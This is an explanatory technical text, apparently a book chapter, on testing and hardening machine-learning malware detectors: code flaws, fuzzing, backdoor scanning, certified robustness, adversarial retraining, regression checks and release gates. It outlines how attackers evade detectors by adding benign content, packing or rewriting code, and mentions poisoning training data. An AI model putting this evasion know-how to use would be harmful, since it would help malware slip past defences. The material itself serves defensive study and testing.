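The programs that train and run a model can contain ordinary security flaws. In *Shifting Left for Machine Learning*, Bhuiyan, Prowell and colleagues examined 278 open-source projects that use supervised learning, which means training on labelled examples, as malware detectors do. They ran Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for risky patterns without running it, on 36,022 scripts. After removing false alarms by hand, they counted 3,964 security weaknesses of 22 types. About a third were calls to potentially dangerous functions, including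 the one that loads pickle files.

The total overstates the number of weaknesses an attacker could use. Bhuiyan and colleagues counted every call to a dangerous function without checking whether the program used it safely, and they counted each hard-coded password under two types. One example in their list of hard-coded passwords is a marker for unknown words, not a password. The results are more useful as a guide to what reviewers should look for. Scripts whose names or contents marked them as training code contained 24% of the weaknesses, and a flaw there could let an attacker tamper with a model before release.

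Machine-learning libraries have flaws too. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collects 3,049 vulnerabilities from five popular libraries. The number officially recorded in TensorFlow alone rose from 34 in 2020 to 407 by January 2023. Some of that rise may be because more people were looking, but the flaws found in Keras in 2025 show that the problem persists. Before release, a developer should list the exact version of every library in the product and compare the list with public records of known flaws. The same list can go into the bill of materials that some buyers demand.

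Developers also look for unknown flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs and recording which ones make it crash. A wrong verdict normally causes no crash, so a fuzzer would miss it. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Suciu and colleagues solved this by adding code that crashed the program whenever it gave the wrong answer. They tested OpenCV, a library for analysing images, starting with a photo of a face. After 10.1 million alterations, the fuzzer produced a photo in which OpenCV no longer found the face, although other software still displayed it clearly. The fault was in the code that decodes images, so retraining the model would not have fixed it.

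The researchers found seven bugs in all, and three received new entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. One of the three was in libarchive, which unpacks compressed files for Malheur, a tool that groups malware by behaviour. An attacker could use the bug to run code on the analyst's computer. A related bug in Malheur let an attacker submit one corrupted archive that overwrote the features of other files and spoiled their results. The researchers demonstrated this with a standard memory protection switched off, so a real attack would have been harder. The maintainers fixed both bugs in 2016.

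A malware detector is exposed in the same way, because the code that computes its features has to read files made by attackers. Developers can fuzz that code for crashes. They can also make it crash deliberately whenever its features differ from those computed by a second, independent program, so that the fuzzer detects those differences too. Developers should then run each input that crashes the detector through the whole product, because some products treat a file as harmless when a component fails.

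### What static analysis can say about a trained network

Static analysis examines a program without running it. In ordinary code, it can identify the line that loads an untrusted file or contains a password. It can also reveal some properties of a model file, such as which operations the network uses, whether the file contains custom code and whether any parameters are invalid numbers.

Inspecting a model file can't reliably show whether a neural network has learned a harmful rule. The network stores everything it has learned, including any backdoor, in the same large set of numbers, and any one of them may affect many verdicts. Tree models are easier to read, since each branch is a simple test on a feature. But the model's score is the sum of results from hundreds of trees, and a branch that belongs to a backdoor may look just like one that reflects a real property of harmless software.

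Some methods look for backdoors by examining how a trained model responds to inputs. Neural Cleanse, developed for image recognition, searches for a class that the model will assign to inputs after an unusually small change. Severi and colleagues point out that it was designed for models with many classes, whereas a malware detector has only two. Another method removes suspicious neurons, so it can't be used on decision trees, which have no neurons.

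Microsoft's guidance recommends scanning models for backdoors with static analysis tools before approval, but it gives no detection rates for these tools. Before relying on one, a developer should try it on models of the same type as those it will scan, some with planted backdoors and some without, and count how many of each it flags.

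## Proving that a detector resists a class of changes

When an attack search fails, a better search might still succeed. A certificate removes that doubt for a stated class of changes. For a malicious file *z* and a set 𝒯 of permitted changes, it proves that

*s*(φ(*T*(*z*))) ≥ *t* for every *T* in 𝒯,

where φ gives the file's features, *s* is the model's score and *t* the detection threshold, as before. The proof also covers changes that nobody has thought of trying, as long as they belong to 𝒯.

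Developers have to report a certificate with the detector's false-positive rate, as they would an attack result, because even a valid certificate can be of little use. Its usefulness depends just as much on the class of changes 𝒯, since a proof about changes of up to five bytes doesn't cover an attacker who adds 5,000. To obtain a certificate, a developer can design the model so that some changes never help the attacker, have it classify many randomly altered copies of each file and take the majority vote, or run a solver on a trained neural network.

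### Models whose scores can only rise

Many evasion attacks only add harmless-looking content, since removing parts of a program may break it. These attacks work because ordinary models treat some features as evidence that a program is harmless. Suppose a model gives an app 3 points for sending text messages and 2 for reading contacts, subtracts 2 for containing a popular games library, and flags any app with 4 points or more. If a malicious app sends text messages and reads contacts, an attacker can lower its score from 5 to 3 by adding the library.

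In a monotone model, the score never falls when a feature increases, so the library could count for zero at the lowest. If adding content also never reduces any feature, then φ(*T*(*z*)) is at least φ(*z*) in every entry, and for a file that the model detects

*s*(φ(*T*(*z*))) ≥ *s*(φ(*z*)) ≥ *t*.

That line is the whole proof. It sets no limit on size, so the attacker can add a gigabyte without lowering the score.

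The proof requires both the model and the features to be monotone. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out that common features are not monotone. For example, the EMBER features include the proportion of each byte value, and an attacker can lower one proportion by adding other bytes. They therefore chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without the source code, such as the number of sections in a program. They ran eight attacks on 200 detected malicious files, with a minute for each attack. The table gives the share of files that resisted all eight and the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one (50% is guessing).

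| Model | 40 chosen features: AUC / resisted | EMBER features: AUC / resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% / 100% | 91.6% / 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% / 100% | 87.4% / 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% / 99.0% | 97.5% / 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% / 100% | 92.7% / 73.5% |

With the EMBER features, the monotone models resisted attacks slightly less often than the ordinary ones, so making the model monotone without changing the features did not help. With the 40 chosen features, both kinds of model resisted almost every attack. The attacks were evidently too weak against those features to show how much protection the proof adds, but obtaining the proof clearly reduced accuracy.

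Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any detector that resists a set of changes is equivalent to a monotone model working on suitably transformed features. Their proof orders files by the detector's own score, so it shows that such features exist but not how to find them. They tried to learn the features from 1,033 examples of attacks. For example, if attackers swap one system function for an equivalent, the count of each function changes but the sum of the two counts does not, so the sum is a safer feature. The resulting network, ERDALT, used the EMBER features and resisted 96% of the time, with an AUC of 93.0%. The researchers call it empirically robust rather than certified, because it has learned only from the attacks in its examples.

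### MALSETS and the price of monotonicity

Accuracy has been the main objection to monotone detectors. In November 2026, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, presented MALSETS, an Android detector that reduces the loss. It starts from a list of text strings extracted from the app, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. A general language model converts each string into numbers, and a small neural network turns those into 200 values, none below zero. For each of the 200 positions, MALSETS keeps only the largest value that any string produced. The score is a weighted sum of these maxima:

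*s* = *b* + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ · maxᵢ *h*ⱼ(*i*), with every *w*ⱼ ≥ 0,

where *h*ⱼ(*i*) is the value of string *i* at position *j*, and *b* is a constant. An extra string can raise a maximum or leave it alone, so it can't lower the score. The small network needs no constraint of its own, which leaves it free to learn complicated patterns.

Converting text directly also lets the model use strings that were absent from its training data. Most earlier detectors for such features keep a fixed list of perhaps 10,000 strings and ignore all others. In the dataset that Herzog and colleagues used, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period did not appear in the training year.

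The researchers trained each detector on Google Play apps from 2021 and updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. They ran five attacks, each of which could add up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps to a malicious one. The weakest picked fragments blindly, two used the detector's outputs, and the strongest had full access to the model. In every month, all five attacks failed to make MALSETS miss any app it had detected before modification. A proof had already ruled out such evasion, so the attacks mainly tested the implementation for bugs.

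The next table shows the price, as F1 scores on unaltered apps.

| Design | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network with a fixed list of features | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MALSETS design | 48.1 | 38.4 |

The white-box attack evaded each of the four ordinary versions at least 96.5% of the time and never evaded the monotone ones. Making MALSETS monotone cut its F1 score by a fifth, to 38.4, the smallest relative loss of the four. That score is still higher than those of most ordinary detectors in the study, but it is low. If missed malware and false alarms were equally common, the detector would find 38% of the malware, and 62% of its alarms would be false. The zero evasion rate applies only to malware that the detector caught before the attack.

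Part of the loss is unavoidable. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, a monotone model must score the harmless app at least as high, so it can't flag the malware without flagging both. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of the malware when using the fixed list of 10,000 features, but for only 3% when all strings were available.

Whether monotonicity is worth the lower F1 score depends on how the product would otherwise respond to attacks. In another experiment, the attacker altered every malicious app from January 2022 onward, and the altered apps entered the monthly updates. The ordinary version of MALSETS learned from them and recovered to an F1 score of 36.7. When the attacker also made the apps look so harmless that the update process was unlikely to select them for labelling, the ordinary version scored 30.3. The monotone version scored 38.4 in both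 cases, which was 1.7 and 8.1 points higher, but it scored 9.7 points lower than the ordinary version without attacks. A product that analysts can't update every month would have more to gain from monotonicity.

A developer who copies the idea has to constrain every step that could lower the detector's score. Herzog and colleagues tried an ordinary network with only its last layer constrained. The white-box attack still succeeded every time, and the F1 score fell from 37.5 to 17.5.

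### Removing, packing and rewriting content

The proof fails if an attacker can lower a feature's value. The simplest way is to delete something the malware doesn't need, such as a suspicious text message or an unused function. Another is to rewrite part of the program so that it does the same job through different system functions. The old features disappear, and if the new ones count for less, the score can drop below the threshold.

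Packing can remove nearly all the evidence at once. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and wraps it in a small loader that restores it when it runs. A static detector then reads only the loader and unreadable data, so most of the original program's features are gone. A product that unpacks files before scoring them can restore the assumption that most of the evidence survives, but only for packers it can undo.

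Herzog and colleagues did not test removal or obfuscation, so their zero evasion rate does not cover those changes. Gimenez and colleagues argue that some removals require the malware's source code, which a criminal who rents the malware may not have. That argument is reasonable for some attackers, but the people who wrote the malware do have the code.

Monotonicity also doesn't protect harmless software from being flagged. An attacker who wants a competitor's program flagged can add suspicious strings to it, which can raise its score but never lower it. Herzog and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the same trick to poison the training data, by adding malicious features to files labeled harmless.

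### Voting on copies with bytes deleted at random

Randomised deletion covers removed and rewritten bytes as well as added ones, but only up to a fixed number. The detector makes many copies of a file and deletes each byte of each copy with probability *p*. It flags the file if a model classifies more than half of the copies as malicious.

Let *m* be the share of malicious votes for the original file, and suppose an attacker replaces *r* of its bytes. Imagine applying the same random deletions to the original and the altered file. With probability *p*ʳ, the deletions remove all *r* of the positions that differ. The two copies are then identical and get the same vote. The votes can differ only in the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − *p*ʳ, so the altered file's share *m*′ satisfies

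*m*′ ≥ *m* − (1 − *p*ʳ).

The verdict is safe while the right-hand side stays above one half. With *p* = 0.97 and *m* = 0.99, 0.97²² is about 0.512, so at least 0.99 − (1 − 0.512) = 50.2% of the votes remain malicious for 22 bytes. For 23 bytes, the guarantee falls to 48.6%, so the certificate covers up to 22 bytes.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) derives the same bound and proves that it also holds for any mixture of *r* replacements, insertions and deletions. The paper applies the method to MalConv, the raw-byte network. At a deletion probability of 97%, the median certificate was 22 bytes on both datasets, as in the example. This is the maximum possible at that probability, because *p*ʳ has to exceed one half even when the vote is unanimous, and 0.97²³ is below one half. The developer can raise this limit only by deleting more of each file, not by improving the model.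 The table shows the effect on one of the datasets.

| Deletion probability | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certificate | As a share of file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 98.9% | None | None |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 0.009% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 0.056% |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 0.227% |

A model can still classify 96.5% of files correctly from only one byte in 200. On the second dataset, drawn from VirusTotal, accuracy fell much more, from 98.9% to 92.1% at a deletion probability of 97%.

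Malware authors have no reason to limit their changes to 22 bytes, since adding padding takes almost no effort. Demetrio and colleagues' gradient attacks, for example, added as much as 4 kilobytes. Certifying 4,096 changed bytes by a majority vote would require *p* to be at least 99.983%, which would leave the model with about 40 bytes of a 240-kilobyte file.

A certificate sounds stronger when described by the number of files it covers. By Huang and colleagues' calculation, a 128-byte certificate for a 10-kilobyte file covers more than 10⁶⁰⁶ different files, but an attacker who inserts 129 bytes produces a file outside that set. The researchers defend the size of their certificates by noting that fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches they found with a common set of signature rules. Small edits can defeat signatures, but that doesn't give an attacker a reason to keep edits small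 when the target is a learned model.

Developers care much more about malware passing as harmless than the reverse, so they can flag a file on far less than half the votes. If the required share is *v*, the limit becomes *p*ʳ ≥ *v*, so a lower *v* allows a larger *r*. With *p* = 99.5%, Huang and colleagues raised the median certificate for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. By the formula, this corresponds to flagging a file when only about 5% of the copies look malicious. A developer would have to check the false-positive rate at that setting, because overall accuracy can hide an intolerable number of false alarms.

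The guarantee is also statistical, because *m* can't be computed exactly. The detector estimates it from a sample of copies and uses a cautious lower limit. If all 1,000 copies in a sample get a malicious vote, the tester can be 95% confident that *m* is at least 99.7%. Each certificate takes around 1,000 runs of the model, although the copies are short.

Random deletion can help against changes beyond the certified size, though the evidence for this comes from tests and is not part of the guarantee. Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks with no limit on the number of changes, and four of them succeeded less often against the voting detector than against ordinary MalConv.

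Later work has extended the method without solving the size problem for malware. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion probability with the length of the input. They report certificates covering up to 10³⁰ times as many inputs, but on text tasks, not malware. In a 200-word text with a vocabulary of 50,000, each additional word replacement multiplies the number of possible inputs by up to ten million, so a 10³⁰-fold increase may amount to about five more edits.

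*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that randomly removes and adds noise to a file's features instead of its bytes. The certificate covers changes to those features only up to a certain size. A developer would still have to work out how much the features change when an attacker edits a real program.

### Solving for the worst case in a neural network

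Neural-network verification does not modify the model. A program called a solver takes the network and a range for each input, and tries to prove that no combination of inputs within those ranges changes the verdict.

A toy network has one input *x* between −1 and 1 and two neurons, *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*). It flags a file if the score *s* = 1.5 − *a* − *b* is zero or more. The solver first passes the ranges through the network. Each neuron can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the score lies between −0.5 and 1.5, which doesn't prove that the file is always flagged. This range is too wide because *a* and *b* can't both be above zero, so the solver splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is at least zero, *b* is zero and the score is at least 0.5. If *x* is at most zero, *a* is zero and the score is again at least 0.5. The network flags the file in both cases, which completes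 the proof.

Real solvers calculate tighter bounds than these, but the best ones still combine bounding with splitting. A run ends in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. A counterexample is an actual input that changes the verdict, so the solver also works as an attack. Timeouts are common because each unsettled neuron can double the number of cases to check, and 50 such neurons could produce about 10¹⁵ cases.

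The clearest published results for malware come from Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*. Their detectors used 2,381 features similar to EMBER's but were tiny, with at most 16 neurons between input and output. The researchers let every feature vary by a set percentage of its range and tried to certify the verdicts on 100 files, 43 of them malicious. For the largest network, the better of two solvers certified all 100 files when features could vary by 0.01%, but only 34 at 0.1%. Each file took about a second or less.

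When only the 39 features measured on a continuous scale or as large counts could change by 0.1%, the solvers certified all 100 files. The higher figure applies to a much weaker attacker, who must leave over 98% of the features unchanged. Robinette and colleagues also observe that many of the permitted changes are meaningless. A feature that records whether a program contains a certain section is either 0 or 1, so it can't change by 0.1% in a real file.

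The researchers also tested networks that sort malware into 25 families using images whose pixels each represent one byte. As the permitted change per pixel grew from 1/255 to 3/255 of the brightness scale, one solver's average time on the largest network rose from 85 to 710 seconds. These proofs cover images that match no working program, but they don't cover the most ordinary attack, which is inserting bytes into the file. A single byte inserted near the start shifts every later byte and can change most of the image.

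Solvers have improved since then, and researchers compare them in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Three solvers settled all 186 questions about a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, in under two minutes per question. On 60 questions about image networks, chosen to span a range of difficulty, the winner settled 63%. The competition also includes an image network with 138 million parameters, though some of the questions about it let only a few pixels change. The difficulty therefore depends on both the size of the network and the number of neurons that can switch on or off within the permitted range.

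The 2025 and 2026 competitions both included a malware benchmark called Malbeware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that some solvers settled many of the benchmark's questions in 7 to 50 seconds, either by a proof or by a counterexample, although several others returned no answer to the same questions. At that speed, a developer could check a few thousand files overnight on several machines, but not every file a product scans.

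Solvers contain bugs. In 2026, the fourth-placed solver gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues explain that many solvers model exact arithmetic, whereas a real network rounds its results, so a score very close to the threshold may fall on the other side in practice. A developer can reduce both risks by running two independent solvers and requiring a small margin above the threshold.

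The larger problem for security products is choosing which changes the proof should cover. Herzog and colleagues' comparison included LSE-Forest, a tree-based detector designed to make resistance to small numerical changes easy to verify. The white-box attack, which adds code fragments, enabled all the malware that LSE-Forest had detected to evade it.

### Using a certificate in a release decision

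Attack tests give an upper limit on the robust detection rate, and certificates can give a lower limit. In the earlier example, the model still detected 720 of 1,000 malicious files after an attack, so the rate was at most 72%. If certificates cover 650 of those files, the rate is at least 65%. The model detected the other 70 files after the attack, but no certificate covers them, so they are the natural ones to attack next. The two limits are comparable only if the attack and the certificates use the same permitted changes and the detection threshold that the released product will use.

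A developer can also check a monotone design automatically on every build. One test can confirm that the constrained weights are still at or above zero. Another can add content to sample files in every permitted way and confirm that no feature value falls. The second test matters because ordinary product changes can break the proof. For example, if someone speeds up the feature extractor by making it stop after the first 10 megabytes, an attacker may be able to push the malicious part out of range by adding content in front of it.

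Certificates from voting or from a solver apply to particular files and one trained model, so the developer must recompute them after retraining. The developer should report the kind and size of change, the share of malicious test files covered and the false-positive rate. A product certified against, for example, changes of up to 22 bytes should still go through every attack test, because those tests routinely use far larger changes.

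When a proof covers additions of any size, the developer can keep only a few additive attacks to catch bugs and spend the rest of the testing time on packing, removal and rewriting.

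## Fixing weaknesses, retesting and deciding whether to ship

When an attack gets an altered malicious file past the product, the developer needs to find out why before fixing anything. In an invented example, adding text from harmless installers gets 60 of 300 malicious files past a Windows malware model that had previously detected all 300.

The developer first sends the 60 files through the whole product at the threshold that will ship. If other layers stop nearly all of them, the problem is less urgent, though an attacker may later adapt to those layers. The developer then reduces each change to the smallest part that still works and looks for the cause. If the feature extractor stops reading large files too early, a programmer can fix the code, and retraining would not help. If the model has learned to treat the added text as a sign of harmless software, the developer has to change the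 model or put another defense in front of it. Trying the same change on other malware families shows how far the problem extends.

### Retraining on evasive files

The most common repair for a learned weakness is adversarial training. The developer generates evasive versions of known malware, labels them malicious, adds them to the training data and retrains. Ideally, the model would train against the best attack on itself. For a model with parameters θ, this means choosing θ to minimise the average of

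*L*(*s*_θ(φ(*T*\*(*z*))), *y*),

where *L* measures the error, *y* is the correct label, and *T*\* is the allowed change to a malicious file *z* that most helps the attacker against that particular model. Harmless files stay unchanged. The difficulty is that *T*\* depends on θ. After retraining, the old evasive files may no longer work, but the attacker can search for new ones. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation, because solving the developer's problem requires solving the attacker's problem inside it.

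In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (April 2026), Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues compared ordinary training, one round of adversarial training, and repeated rounds that approximate the bilevel solution. For each of three Windows malware families, they used 250 malicious and 250 harmless files with EMBER features. The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the attacker was MAB-Malware. In the repeated version, they attacked each new model, added the successful files to those from earlier rounds, and retrained, stopping when the attack produced no new successful files. The table shows the share of malicious test files that evaded each detector.

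| Malware family | Ordinary training | One adversarial round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round of retraining was enough to stop most attacks on Mokes but made little difference for DCRat. The attacker produced 155 new evasive DCRat files in each of three successive rounds, then none in the next. A developer who gave up after two rounds would have concluded that retraining didn't work. Progress on Strab was uneven, with successive rounds producing 128, 118, 25, 99 and finally one new evasive file.

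These rates come from only about 50 malicious test files per family. The 1.89% for Strab represents a single file, and the reported hundredfold rise in the number of queries an attacker needs, from 31 to 3,118, is also based on one file. The experiment used only about 50 harmless test files, too few to show whether the false-positive rate stayed near 0.1%. Training and testing also used the same attack tool. Li and colleagues had found that training on one attack gave little or no protection against another, so the results in the last column may not hold for a different tool.

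Adversarial training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, according to Raff, Benaroch and Farris in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Their figure draws on research into neural networks. A small tree model would take far less computing to retrain, but the developer still has to rerun the attack in every round. Jurečková and colleagues used only 500 files per family to keep the work manageable.

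Security companies train this way too. CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023) describes an automated pipeline with a separate generator for each supported file format. A generator might modify a malicious program by adding a megabyte of random English words or sections of code from a harmless program. CrowdStrike says the pipeline can quickly produce millions of unique, working programs. In one experiment, gradually adding more of them to the training data raised the detection rate from 80% to 90% at a fixed false-positive rate, which halves the share of malware missed. The company also reports a 19% increase in malware that the model still detects with high confidence.

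This is the vendor's own account, and it leaves out the false-positive rate, the number of test files and whether the test included attacks that the generators don't make. It still shows that a large vendor considered the method practical in 2023. The 2026 comparison suggests that retraining on one batch of evasive files may achieve little, so it is worth asking such a vendor how many times it attacks and retrains each model.

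### Removing features or adding a detector

If attackers can easily change a feature, the developer can train the model without it. In *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) ranked an Android detector's features by how useful they were to an attacker and removed the top 220. Detection of altered malware rose from under 15% to about 78%, but detection of ordinary malware fell by 7.34 percentage points, to 87.78%.

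The 78% is probably too optimistic. The researchers had altered the apps using a different ranking of features and did not adapt them to the new detector, whereas a real attacker would look for whatever the new detector still relied on. Gimenez and colleagues' experiment with 40 hard-to-reduce features is better evidence because they attacked each model directly. They also found more resistance to attack, with some loss of accuracy.

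A third repair leaves the model unchanged and adds a second detector that looks for signs of tampering. This adds false alarms. If the main model wrongly flags 0.08% of harmless files and the second detector flags another 0.03%, the product exceeds a 0.1% limit on false alarms, and the developer has to raise one of the thresholds and miss more malicious files. The retest must also include attacks aimed at both detectors together, like those that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi used to defeat four defences of this kind.

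Most developers don't have time between a failed test and the release date to redesign the model, for example with a monotone score or Gmail's secret scrambling.

### Malware that only the old model caught

A repaired model can be better overall and still miss malware that the old model caught. In another invented example, the old model catches 9,500 of 10,000 malicious files and the new one catches 9,600.

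| | New model catches | New model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model catches | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Old model misses | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The detection rate has risen by one percentage point, but 150 files that the product used to block now get through. The regression rate is 150 out of 9,500, or 1.6%. The developer can calculate it only by comparing the two models' results file by file, since the totals would be the same if the new model had caught 100 more files and lost none. An attacker who still has one of those 150 files can reuse it unchanged.

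An updated model may miss malware that the old one caught. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) calls this security regression and compares it to reopening a vulnerability that the developer had already patched. Signatures can keep blocking the exact files that the old model caught, but may miss versions that an attacker has slightly modified. *Robustness Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* shows that attacks that failed against the old model can also succeed against the new one, even when the developer updated it to make it more robust. The developer should therefore keep every altered file from earlier tests, including those the old model detected, and test the new model on all of them. The developer should also rerun the old attack methods against the new model to search for new altered files that evade it.

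How often regression occurs depends on the model and the update method. Some developers train a new model from scratch on all their data, while others continue training the old model on new files. *Regression aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* tested five methods that continue training the old model on three datasets, and found that up to 3% to 6% of previously detected malware went undetected after an update. To reduce regression, the study adds a training penalty for errors on files that the old model classified correctly. But if the penalty is too strong, the new model may copy the old one too closely to learn much.

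In 2024, researchers proposed a plug-in that developers can chain to an existing Windows malware detector. They were concerned that hardening a model against evasion could make it miss threats it had previously recognised. If the original model stays the same and the product blocks any file that either component flags, it will still catch all the malware it caught before. This makes the plug-in attractive as an urgent repair, but it can create new false alarms, and the original model will go out of date unless the developer eventually updates it.

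A new release can also flag harmless files that the previous one passed. CrowdStrike described these "surprise" false positives in March 2025. Customers find them especially annoying because the program was working the day before. They can occur even when the overall false-positive rate hasn't changed, because the developer sets the threshold to flag a fixed share of harmless files. If the new model stops flagging one, it must start flagging another.

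CrowdStrike tried to reduce surprise false positives by training each new model to rank harmless files by suspicion in roughly the same order as the old one. In two experiments, surprise false positives fell from 32 to 26 and from 59 to 53, while the new models caught seven and six fewer malicious files, respectively, out of tens of thousands. Each drop of six false positives could easily be due to chance, so these results do not establish that the method works well.

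Retraining can also change how other parts of the product behave. Google Cloud gives the example of a system that raises an alert if a model's score for a web address exceeds 0.9, or if it exceeds 0.5 and the address is on a blacklist. If retraining raises the scores of all .com addresses, both rules will behave differently even though nobody has edited them. The developer therefore has to retest the whole product after changing the model and adjust such rules where necessary.

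### Why the test files must be newer

Once released, a product scans files that appeared after its model was trained, so the test files should also be newer than the training files. If the developer shuffles two years of files and picks the test set at random, the model may train on a malware variant from June and then be tested on a close relative from May. It may then score well only because it recognised the relative. A random split also hides the accuracy a model loses as malware writers change their methods. Ponte and colleagues ranked 30 Windows detectors and concluded that results on an ordinary test set are useless on their own for judging how a model will perform in production.

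For a release on 1 July, a developer might train on files that first appeared before March, set the threshold using harmless files from March, and test on files from April and May. Leaving out June gives the labels time to settle, since antivirus products often change their verdicts in a file's first weeks. Li and colleagues note that checking the newest files more quickly requires either an expert to analyse the program by hand or a slow run in a sandbox, and neither is practical for large numbers of files.

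This schedule means shipping a model that wasn't trained on any data from the past four months. The developer could retrain on all data up to May just before release, but the test results would not apply to the retrained model. If fresh data matters enough to retrain, the developer has to repeat the attacks and the regression check on the final model, using whatever reliable labels exist for June.

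Dividing data by date alone doesn't keep related files apart. CrowdStrike (2025) compared two ways of dividing data for a model that judges the behaviour of running programs. One was random, and the other kept each computer's data together because observations from the same computer tend to resemble each other. The company then measured the model's performance on later data from other computers. The random division had overestimated this performance, and keeping each computer's data together had given a closer estimate.

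A malware file and all its altered versions should go into the same set, either training or test. At least one attack method should stay out of training so that testers can check whether the repair works against attacks other than the one that prompted it.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the repaired model withstands an attack on 300 files. If the attack's true success rate were *p* and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no evasions would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

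*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

If no files evade detection in a test, the upper limit on the true evasion rate is about three divided by the number of files tested. If the true rate were any higher, a result of zero would occur less than one time in twenty. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 files with no evasions. The zeros that Jurečková and colleagues report for about 50 files are compatible with true evasion rates of up to roughly 6%.

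The bound applies only to the attack that the tester ran, with its budget and settings, and to malware like that in the sample, so it does not cover a better search or a different malware family. It also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 files are variants of 12 programs, and the attack either succeeds on every variant of a program or fails on all of them, the tester effectively has 12 trials and an upper bound of 22%.

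Repeated testing weakens the evidence further. If a developer trains ten versions of a model, each with a true evasion rate of 1%, and tests each on a new sample of 300 files, there is about a 40% chance that at least one version will show no evasions. If the developer ships that version and reports only its result, a lucky sample will look like a successful repair. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing among versions with one set of files and keeping another set for a single final test.

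### An example release gate

A release gate is a set of limits that these measurements must meet before the product ships. The developer has to set the limits before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to excuse a near miss. The gate below is an invented example, and its limits are not an industry standard. It applies to the repaired model from the earlier examples, at the threshold that will ship. The upper bounds are at 95% confidence.

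| Check | Limit | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of unaltered malware | At least 95% of 10,000 newer files | 9,600 caught (96%) | Pass |
| False positives | Upper bound below 0.1% on 100,000 newer harmless files | 80 flagged (0.08%), upper bound 0.096% | Pass |
| False positives on essential programs | None on the watch list | None | Pass |
| Attack that prompted the repair | Upper bound below 5% on 300 independent files | 4 evasions (1.3%), upper bound about 3% | Pass |
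| Attack kept out of training | Success rate no higher than against the current release | 12%, compared with 14% | Pass |
| Regressions | At most 1% of the malware that the current release catches | 150 of 9,500 (1.6%) | Fail |

The model fails, but the developer still has to decide what to do next. Suppose 120 of the 150 lost files belong to one malware family. The developer could add more files from that family, retrain and run the whole gate again, or ship the model with signatures for the lost files and accept that slightly modified versions may get through. Waiting is also risky, because the current release still lets 20% of malware through when an attacker adds text from harmless installers. If the lost family disappeared years ago, shipping now may well be safer than waiting. If it is ransomware in active use, the 1.6% matters more than the improved average.

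The people who built the model should not be able to grant themselves an exception, since they have a deadline to meet. One sensible option is to give that power to a named senior person who is responsible for the product's security and doesn't report to the development team. The testers would advise on the risk but not approve the exception. The exception should record the failed check, the reason for shipping anyway, any temporary protection, and a date by which the developer must fix the problem or withdraw the model. Some release conditions may deserve no exceptions, such as a requirement that the model not wrongly block part of the operating system, because that mistake could stop thousands of customers' computers from working.

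### How much is this work worth?

Some security researchers think developers can easily spend too much on defending against evasion. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), a group that included university and industry researchers, argue that actual attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that companies have understandably given sophisticated attacks a low priority.

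Apruzzese and colleagues draw part of their evidence from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages, which went to human experts. The researchers found that the vast majority of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in the training data. A small sample of the rest used tricks that had been known for decades. The researchers also searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved a calculated evasion attack.

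The phishing evidence is incomplete because the researchers looked only at pages for which the detector's result was uncertain. A phishing page that the detector confidently classified as legitimate would not have been in the sample. It is also not possible to tell from an altered page or file whether its author used a gradient, a substitute model or guesswork. The researchers acknowledge in their conference slides that they cannot yet prove the claim in their paper's title.

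Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, however, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. An attacker in a hurry might prefer the approach with more queries, so a defence that doubles the number of queries needed doesn't necessarily double the attacker's work.

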